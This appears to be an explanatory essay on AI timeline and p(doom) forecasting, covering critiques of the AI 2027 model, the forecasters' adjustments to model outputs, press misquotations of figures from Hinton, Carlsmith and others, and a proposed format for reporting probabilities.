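In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the code of the model published with *AI 2027* and wrote a long critique. The critique didn't cover the group's all-things-considered forecast, because the group had published so little about how it arrived at the adjustment. The group gave its reasons in later rounds, which makes those forecasts much easier to criticize.

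One of the critic's main criticisms was of a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Another reader replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The critic objected that the group had treated the 10% as certain and had given little reason to prefer this curve to the many others that grow faster than exponentially.

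Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for the curve, and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical results. They didn't accept that these problems undermined their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland thought it was worth publishing the least bad model available, so that others could see the reasoning and improve on it.

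Lifland also defended faster-than-exponential growth, and repeated his argument in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He expects AI eventually to beat the best people at tasks of any length, at which point its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite. This is a good argument that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland acknowledged in the interview that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and is one of the method's biggest limitations.

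The choice of curve can change a forecast far more than the adjustment from model output to personal belief. In December 2025, Kokotajlo tried an ordinary exponential curve without changing his other inputs. This moved his date for an Automated Coder five years, from 2029 to 2034, while the adjustment he made afterward was only one year. Using a more recent, faster doubling time brought the date back to 2030. The group cited disagreement about the curve as one of its reasons for adding the uplift and revenue methods, so the critic was right about the model's weakest part, whether or not the dates are right.

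### Whether the model shapes the belief

Some readers of this exchange had a more basic complaint. One suspected that the authors had tuned the model's many adjustable inputs until its output matched their intuitions. That reader would give some weight to the intuitions of people with a good record of predicting AI, but considered them a completely different kind of evidence from a trend that anyone could extrapolate. Another, who had followed the drafts of *AI 2027*, thought the curve-fitting had hardly influenced what the authors believed, and saw it as a check that the story wasn't absurd.

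Kokotajlo replied that this was "somewhat accurate" but understated the model's role. As best he and Lifland could reconstruct, they had set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began, based on general arguments and a very crude early model. Later modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028, but they did not rewrite the story because that would have taken a lot of work and changed little of importance. They would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

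The models have changed the group's forecasts. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because an early version of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI was helping programmers less than the group had thought. In November it returned to 2035, after early results from the next model.

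But the forecasters' intuitions also influence the model. Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so his intuition partly determined the model's date. Any agreement between that date and his own belief is therefore partly circular. Lifland described a partial remedy in the interview. To set the shape of the growth curve, he first estimated how much harder some tasks were than others, without knowing what curve his estimates would imply, and then fitted the curve to them. He also gave some weight to matching past data.

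### Whether the adjustments helped

In December 2025 Lifland was glad he had made his first adjustment, from the model's December 2028 estimate for a superhuman coder to his own estimate of 2030, because 2030 now seemed more accurate to him. No superhuman coder had arrived to test either date, so he was comparing his old belief with his new one, which he had formed partly from a new model whose median inputs gave December 2031.

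Forecasts since then have moved the other way. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR thought the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) inferred from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

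All the forecasters who wrote the November update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for that milestone was the start of 2035.

If they are right this time, the unadjusted dates of 2027 and 2028 will have been better than Lifland's 2030. That would only partly vindicate the old model, because its dates were early partly due to errors. It didn't account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. The replacement model's lower estimate of AI's help, which includes fixes for both problems, moved the date about two years later. The old model's dates could be right despite these errors only if it also underestimated something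 else.

Lifland's December adjustments had mixed results by the same standard. Moving the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 took him further from what he came to believe within a year, but speeding up the later stages took him closer. Kokotajlo's extra year of caution also took him further from his later view, and his one-month change in August was too small to judge.

The adjustment for unknown mistakes is the most questionable. A model can be wrong in either direction, and Lifland had a specific reason to expect his to be too early, since his previous model had been full of errors that made it so. But during this period, most forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd found that this was true of his own forecasts from March 2025, and that the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. A reader who had assumed that whatever those leaders promised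 in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. On that evidence, the group was right to give weight to company researchers in April 2026, and may have given them too little.

This doesn't settle whether adjusting is a good idea in general. The November forecasts could be wrong, and the forecasters who revised their views that month were mostly responding to one report about one company. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several other people who changed their timelines after reading the report, and many skeptics who didn't. Agreement among people who changed their views after reading the same report adds little to the evidence in it.

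The November surprise also shows how a forecaster can learn that a model is inadequate before its main prediction can be checked. Suppose a reader had been 60% sure that Kokotajlo's version was adequate, and thought such a speed-up had a 4% chance if it was and a 20% chance if it wasn't. Her confidence that it is adequate would then fall to 0.6 × 4% ÷ (0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20%), or 23%. METR's estimate is uncertain, so her confidence should fall by somewhat less than that.

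Lifland and colleagues responded to the surprise in two ways. They kept the model and discarded every simulation that didn't match the reported speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering the simulations is the right response if the model is sound and events are merely unusual, but if the model is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, which is a good reason not to adopt the February date as a belief.

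### Cotra's forecasts and Epoch AI's weights

Ajeya Cotra also has a model date and a personal one, but the two are harder to compare. Her 2020 biological anchors model, based on brains and evolution, gave a median of 2052. Two years later she published a personal median of 2040. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, she still used the same model for the later figure. She had loosened her definition of transformative AI and become more confident that scaling up existing methods would be enough. The 12-year change therefore combines new evidence with a new definition, which makes it a poor measure of how far she distrusted her model at any one time.

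The review separates models from judgements. Epoch AI's staff weighted Cotra's model and four others, and also weighted five forecasts by people or groups according to how well calibrated they thought each forecaster was. The weighted average of the models has a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgements. Epoch AI took this gap as a sign that people's beliefs draw on a lot of information that none of the models contains. Part of the gap may also come from how Epoch AI averaged the forecasts, using probabilities for the models but odds for the judgements.

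Epoch AI was cautious about the weights, so neither 2089 nor 2045 is necessarily what its staff believe. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 83%, and another gave it 42%. Even someone who considers a model the best of five can think its date is decades too late.

A more recent forecast by Cotra gives a cleaner pair of numbers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026. In January the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by December. She raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she thought her forecast already looked much too conservative. The measurement was so noisy, however, that the true figure could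 have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

Her forecast may be hard to score even when the year is over. Cotra noted in March that METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

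## Quoting and labelling the numbers

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which corrects articles about the group's new forecast in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. According to Lifland, most of them mistook a date from the group's model for Kokotajlo's own estimate.

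### The newspapers and the AI Futures website

When the group released the model at the end of December 2025, its website by default displayed dates based on Lifland's median inputs, as a note in the top left corner explained. The group complained that all the papers except Inc nevertheless implied that these dates were Kokotajlo's view, and that the same papers compared them with 2027, the year it had considered the most likely single year in *AI 2027*. Both forecasters' medians were already later than 2027 when that scenario came out.

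The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2034 as the group's "revised prediction" for superintelligence. That can't have been Lifland's own median, because his median for top-expert-dominating AI was January 2035, and superintelligence can't arrive before that milestone. The 2034 date didn't come from Kokotajlo's inputs either, since his median for the same milestone was December 2030.

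The Independent kept the two men's numbers apart better than the correction suggests. It attributed 2034 to the group's modeling and separately quoted Kokotajlo's own "around 2030". But it presented his remark as an explanation of the December revision, when he had made it in November, according to the group's records. TechCentral.ie, which the group didn't mention, made the mistake more plainly on January 7. It reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had revised their predictions, moving the expected arrival of superintelligence to 2034.

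The displayed date needed a label even as a model output, because setting every input to its median doesn't always give the median of the simulations. Suppose a project has three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. Each stage has a median of one year, so the median inputs give a total of three years. But there is a 78% chance that at least one stage takes six years, and the median total is eight years. The group warns that the two figures sometimes differ significantly in its own model.

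After the articles appeared, the group made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. A reporter who copies the default result now uses the right person's inputs, but still reports the model's output instead of Kokotajlo's all-things-considered estimate. In December 2025, for example, the model with his inputs gave 2029 for an Automated Coder, while his own median was 2030.

The group also wrote to each publication's contact address. One of the authors reported in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that only one publication replied, and that it denied anything was wrong. A reader advised writing directly to the journalists and their editors, which might work better. But it is easier to prevent the mistake by giving the most prominent place to the number you want people to quote.

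### What readers lose when they take an output for a belief

Quoting a model's output as its author's belief leaves out any corrections the author made to it. The default dates, for example, don't show that Lifland thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes and underestimated the speed of progress after the Automated Coder.

Readers can also mistake a change of model for a change of mind. The Independent reported that the forecast date for superintelligence had slipped seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Over the same nine months, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Robins's headline figure rose about sixfold in a year, from 2.76% to 17.42%, mostly because he replaced his method. He writes in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* that, for more than one of his inputs, nothing he had seen in the past year had moved him substantially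 in either direction.

Readers who want to allow for model error need to know whether the author has already done so. Before deferring to anyone, Ines corrects her argument's 5% to 8%, by giving the argument an 80% chance of being adequate and falling back on 20% if it isn't. If she publishes the 8% without a label, a reader who takes it for the argument's output may apply the same correction again and get 10.4%. If she publishes only the 5%, a reader who takes it for her considered belief will probably leave it uncorrected.

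### Two numbers from Hinton, usually quoted one at a time

Hinton gave METR both of his numbers within a few seconds, but most people who quote him use only one. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes him as saying that he thinks the risk is "more than 50 percent", but ends the quotation before the 10% to 20%, which he gives immediately afterwards in the recording.

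The website introduces the quotation as one of Hinton's "personal estimates", which is a fair description of an independent impression. But readers can't tell from it that he had a second figure, which he preferred to state in public. The website's editors did qualify another number in the same video, adding a footnote that Hinton had exaggerated when he put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%.

News outlets tend to report only one of Hinton's two estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives only the 10% to 20%, along with his remark to CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". Readers can learn from that remark that the number wasn't calculated, but not that Hinton's own gut feeling was above 50%.

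Researchers have copied both versions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10% to 20%, without a label, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. The 50% comes from another statement, in which Hinton described himself as "kind of 50-50" about whether to be optimistic. A reader comparing the two lists might conclude that he had changed his mind.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also uses 50% for Hinton. It describes several scenarios, gives each one four probabilities, and names a well-known person whose p(doom) is close to the resulting total. Hinton represents a scenario of about 50%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun one of about 0.01%. The totals come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, but the four probabilities are the economists' own, since they knew of no experts who had estimated them. Using 50%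 for Hinton matters little to their main analysis, which is about how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. But anyone using Hinton's opinion to decide whether the real risk is acceptable should start with his 10% to 20%, because, unlike the 50%, it allows for the chance that he is wrong and others are right.

A crowd-edited online table, from which writers often copy p(doom) values, now correctly labels Hinton's 10% to 20% as all things considered and his figure above 50% as an independent impression. It lists 39 people, and nobody else's number has such a label. The closest is a note that safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's 50% reflects his personal uncertainty and assumes that someone creates superintelligence, which leaves open whether he had deferred to anyone. A note on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% gives two of his inputs, a 50% chance of human-level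 AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would then turn against humanity. Multiplying those gives more than 25%, so he must have used something else too.

The table gives the wrong date for an estimate of 5% to 50% by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. It lists May 2025, but Legg gave the estimate in 2011, and an editor looked it up in 2025.

### How people quote Carlsmith's 5%

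Writers who summarize Carlsmith have mostly been careful. *AI probability trees* reprints his six credences with a warning that he "no longer fully endorses these", and another summary adds that he raised his estimate above 10% a year later. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a reader who kept a database of estimates compared Carlsmith's figure with the survey's, but noted that Carlsmith's covered only one type of scenario before 2070 and that most published estimates aren't directly comparable.

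Readers are most likely to find the 5% presented as current in Carlsmith's own writing. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his 2021 announcement of the work, calls the 5% his "current, highly-unstable, subjective estimate". The estimate was current at that time. He also stressed that it reflected his personal views and not those of his employer, Open Philanthropy, so attributing the 5% to the organization would be a separate mistake.

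An old estimate can distort a comparison even if everyone labels it correctly. The superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises finished in May 2023 with an overall probability of 1%, a fifth of his original 5%. But he had been above 10% for a year by then, so their views differed by more than a factor of ten.

### Which number to use

Independent impressions are the right numbers to pool, since they don't count anyone's opinion twice, but they can still share the same errors. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The models didn't see one another's answers, but Kauk cautions against treating them as independent judgements. If a group's errors all have a correlation of ρ with one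 another, averaging *n* estimates is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the 241 models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, they would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters. More reasoning hardly changed the models' answers, so it doesn't seem to add much information they didn't already share.

Whoever makes a bet or policy decision should use their all-things-considered credence. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of catastrophe and cost $150 billion, and a government is willing to pay $50 billion for each percentage point of risk removed. The rule is worth $200 billion at Ines's own estimate of 8%, but only $100 billion at the 4% she believes after deferring. If the decision were up to her, she should reject the rule, even though her own estimate favors it. If she is only an adviser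 and the government is also consulting others, she should report the 8% and explain that it is her estimate before deferring.

Policymakers also need to know what assumptions about their own choices went into a number. Imagine two advisers who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks it would be 50% whatever governments did. The other thinks it would be 5% with an international treaty and 95% without one, and that a treaty is as likely as not. Only the second adviser's estimate gives governments a reason to seek a treaty to reduce the risk. If Anyone Builds It makes a similar objection to p(doom). Its editors would prefer several probabilities, each conditional on a different response by society, and they worry that a single high number will make people think a preventable disaster is inevitable.

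A model output is most useful for finding out where people disagree. Robins wrote in 2025 that he published his reasoning to help people think and argue clearly, not because he was confident in the answer. Carlsmith's 5% no longer reflects his belief, which he later put above 10%. But the six credences behind the 5% still show where the superforecasters disagreed with him, and the later figure doesn't.

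Many people will never form an impression of their own. In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, one participant thought it fairly reasonable for someone who doesn't want to evaluate the arguments to adopt a rough consensus among people they trust. That is a good way to get a number to act on, but anyone averaging opinions should leave such numbers out, because they only repeat opinions that other people already hold.

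### Choosing what to research

Some people think researchers should act on their independent impressions. When Aird said he used his all-things-considered belief to guide his career, a reader replied that if everyone in a community did this, the community might put too much effort into the most likely scenario.

Suppose 100 researchers disagree about which danger matters most. Fifty say a sudden takeover by AI, 30 say a gradual loss of control, and 20 say the misuse of AI by people. If each follows their own impression, they divide their work in the same proportions. If they all defer to one another, they may all come to believe there is a 50% chance that takeover matters most, a 30% chance that loss of control does, and a 20% chance that misuse does. If each then works on the danger most likely to matter most, all 100 will study takeover.

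The reader had two further reasons. People understand their own impressions in much more detail than borrowed views, so a researcher who acts on someone else's view may later discover that it never supported what she did. People also work harder on problems they find convincing.

Aird accepted the last two reasons but only part of the first. He pointed out that people differ in what they are good at. If Alice and Bob disagree about which problem is more important, but each is better suited to the other's problem, both may prefer to swap. He also thought that people with similar beliefs could still spread out deliberately, as investors do with a portfolio. In the example, a researcher who believes the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, and sees that nobody is working on misuse, has a good reason to work on it. The reader answered that this would require knowing what everyone else was doing. Job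 openings might be some evidence of that, since whoever created them may have noticed a gap.

Following impressions needs less coordination, but it reproduces any bias in who joined the field. If people who worry about misuse mostly become police officers or biologists, the community will neglect misuse even though every member is following their own judgement. The argument also depends on having many separate choices. A hundred researchers can split up among three problems, but a government deciding whether to allow the release of one dangerous system is making a single choice, so it needs the best single probability it can get.

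### A form for reporting a probability

A usable report of a p(doom) gives the event, the deadline, any conditions, the kind of number, the date, and the adjustments and the reasons for them. The table lists these details for Carlsmith and Hinton.

| | Carlsmith: 5% | Carlsmith: above 10% | Hinton: above 50% | Hinton: 10–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, with all six premises true | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | "Existential threat" from AI, not defined further | Same |
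| Deadline | 2070 | 2070 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conditions | None: it allows for the chance that nobody can build such AI in time | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Kind | Model output | Credence given without a calculation, possibly after some deference | Independent impression | Belief after deferring, the nearest he gave to all things considered |
| Date | April 2021 | May 2022 | June 2024 | June 2024 |
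| Adjustments and reasons | Inputs include a vague allowance for failed predictions and like-minded friends. Excludes one or two points for other routes. | Higher credences, mainly for premises 2 to 5, with no figures published | None stated | Lowered because people he knows think the risk is smaller. No stated allowance for errors in his reasoning or for base rates. |

The "not stated" entries are useful too, because a reporter who filled in Hinton's deadline from something he said on another occasion could easily create a contradiction. At a constant yearly risk, for example, the 20% within 20 years that Digital Watch reports would be 28% within 30 years, which is above the 10% to 20% he has given for extinction over that period. The two estimates are compatible, since a catastrophe needn't kill everyone, but they would conflict if a reporter treated them as estimates of the same event.

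Few newspapers would print the whole table, but one sentence can give most of what matters: "Hinton said in June 2024 that he personally put the existential threat from AI above 50%, but that 10% to 20% was more plausible once he allowed for other people's opinions."

### Reading a figure without a label

Most published figures will never have a label. A reader can still ask a few questions about one:

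- What has to happen for the event to count, and by when?
- Does the number suppose that someone builds a certain kind of AI, or that governments do nothing?
- Did it come from a calculation, and does its author believe the result?
- Whose opinions had the person heard, and did they move toward them?
- When did the person first say it, and what came next in the original?
- Is it a single estimate, one end of a range, or the mean or median of a group?

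Two Axios articles from September 9, 2026 show why the last question belongs on the list. One reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The other, on the extinction debate, gives only the 25% figure, for things going "really, really badly". Surveys give reporters even more room to choose. When researchers asked AI experts in 2023 about the chance of extinction or a similar disaster within 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. A reporter could truthfully quote either number, though the mean is nearly three times the median and sounds more alarming.

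The event being estimated matters just as much. The AI Risk Spectrum lists Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, at 46%. If Anyone Builds It gives both of his figures: 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and 20% for most humans dying in that period. Both figures are valid, but only the 20% can be compared with somebody else's probability of extinction.

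If these questions don't reveal whether a person had already deferred, a reader can pool the figure under both assumptions. Suppose someone reports 15% in a group whose average is 5%. Her own impression was 15% if she hadn't deferred, or 25% if she had moved halfway toward the group. If using 25% instead of 15% would change the pooled result enough to affect a decision, it is worth writing to ask her.

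### Objections to publishing two numbers

Giving two numbers could confuse the public, who may find even one hard to interpret. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an investment strategist telling a television audience that it is 50/50 whether AI will destroy humanity by mid-century, and viewers naturally taking this as an estimate of how likely the disaster is, when it only expresses how strongly the speaker believes in it. PauseAI's list may add to the misunderstanding by ranking people's p(doom) values alongside Russian roulette and shark attacks, whose odds come from calculation or counting.

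In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argues that explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, and that attaching them to a strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. He recommends ordinary phrases such as "it's risky" for a general audience, and precisely defined events for people who are used to probability. This is sensible advice about when to use numbers, but a published number can still confuse the public, as the different versions of Hinton's opinion show. A reader of the AI Futures correction suggested a standard vocabulary instead, in which words like "likely" would have fixed meanings. That would reduce vagueness, but "likely" could still describe either a model's output or a person's belief.

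Researchers could easily test how much two numbers confuse people. They could show one group of readers Hinton's 10% to 20%, another his figure above 50%, and a third one sentence with both, then ask what odds he would accept in a bet. If the third group answered least accurately, that would be a good reason to publish only the all-things-considered figure in newspapers and give both figures only to specialists.

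The worry that people will choose whichever number suits them is justified, because people with different aims or habits separated Hinton's two numbers even though he stated them together. But if he had published only the lower one, readers could not have known how far it was from his own judgement, and if he had published only the higher one, people would have quoted it as the figure he would act on. When both are published, readers can at least check a selective quotation. An author can make selective quotation harder by putting both numbers in the same sentence and saying which one to quote if there is room for only one.

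Authors can also quote their own numbers selectively. A forecaster whose model gives 2028 and whose personal estimate is 2030 can later cite whichever date turned out closer. She can prevent this by stating in advance which date others should score. They can still score the other date separately, as a test of the model.

Figures like Robins's 17.42% are the easiest to accuse of false precision. Changing only his formula for averaging would have lowered the estimate to 4.9%, so the digits after the decimal point carry no information about AI. They do let readers check his arithmetic, which is a reason to keep them in the working and round the headline figure. Extra digits matter much more near certainty. Axios gives the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while The AI Risk Spectrum gives 99.9%. Humanity's implied chance of survival is one in 10,000 at 99.99% and one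 in 1,000 at 99.9%.

Some writers avoid numbers altogether because readers argue about the number and ignore the reasons for it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests a modest use that doesn't need much precision. Its author might ask an employee of a leading AI company for their p(doom), and would have a very different conversation if the answer were less than 1% than if it were 80%. The author doesn't think the number is very useful between two people who already know the arguments.

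Even when rounded, both numbers are needed unless they differ by less than the uncertainty in either. Kokotajlo could have left out his one-month adjustment in August 2026 and said that he agreed with his model. Ines, rounding to the nearest five points, would report 5% from her argument, 10% before deferring and 5% afterward. These crude figures still show that she thinks her argument understates the risk and that she lowered her own estimate because of the panel.
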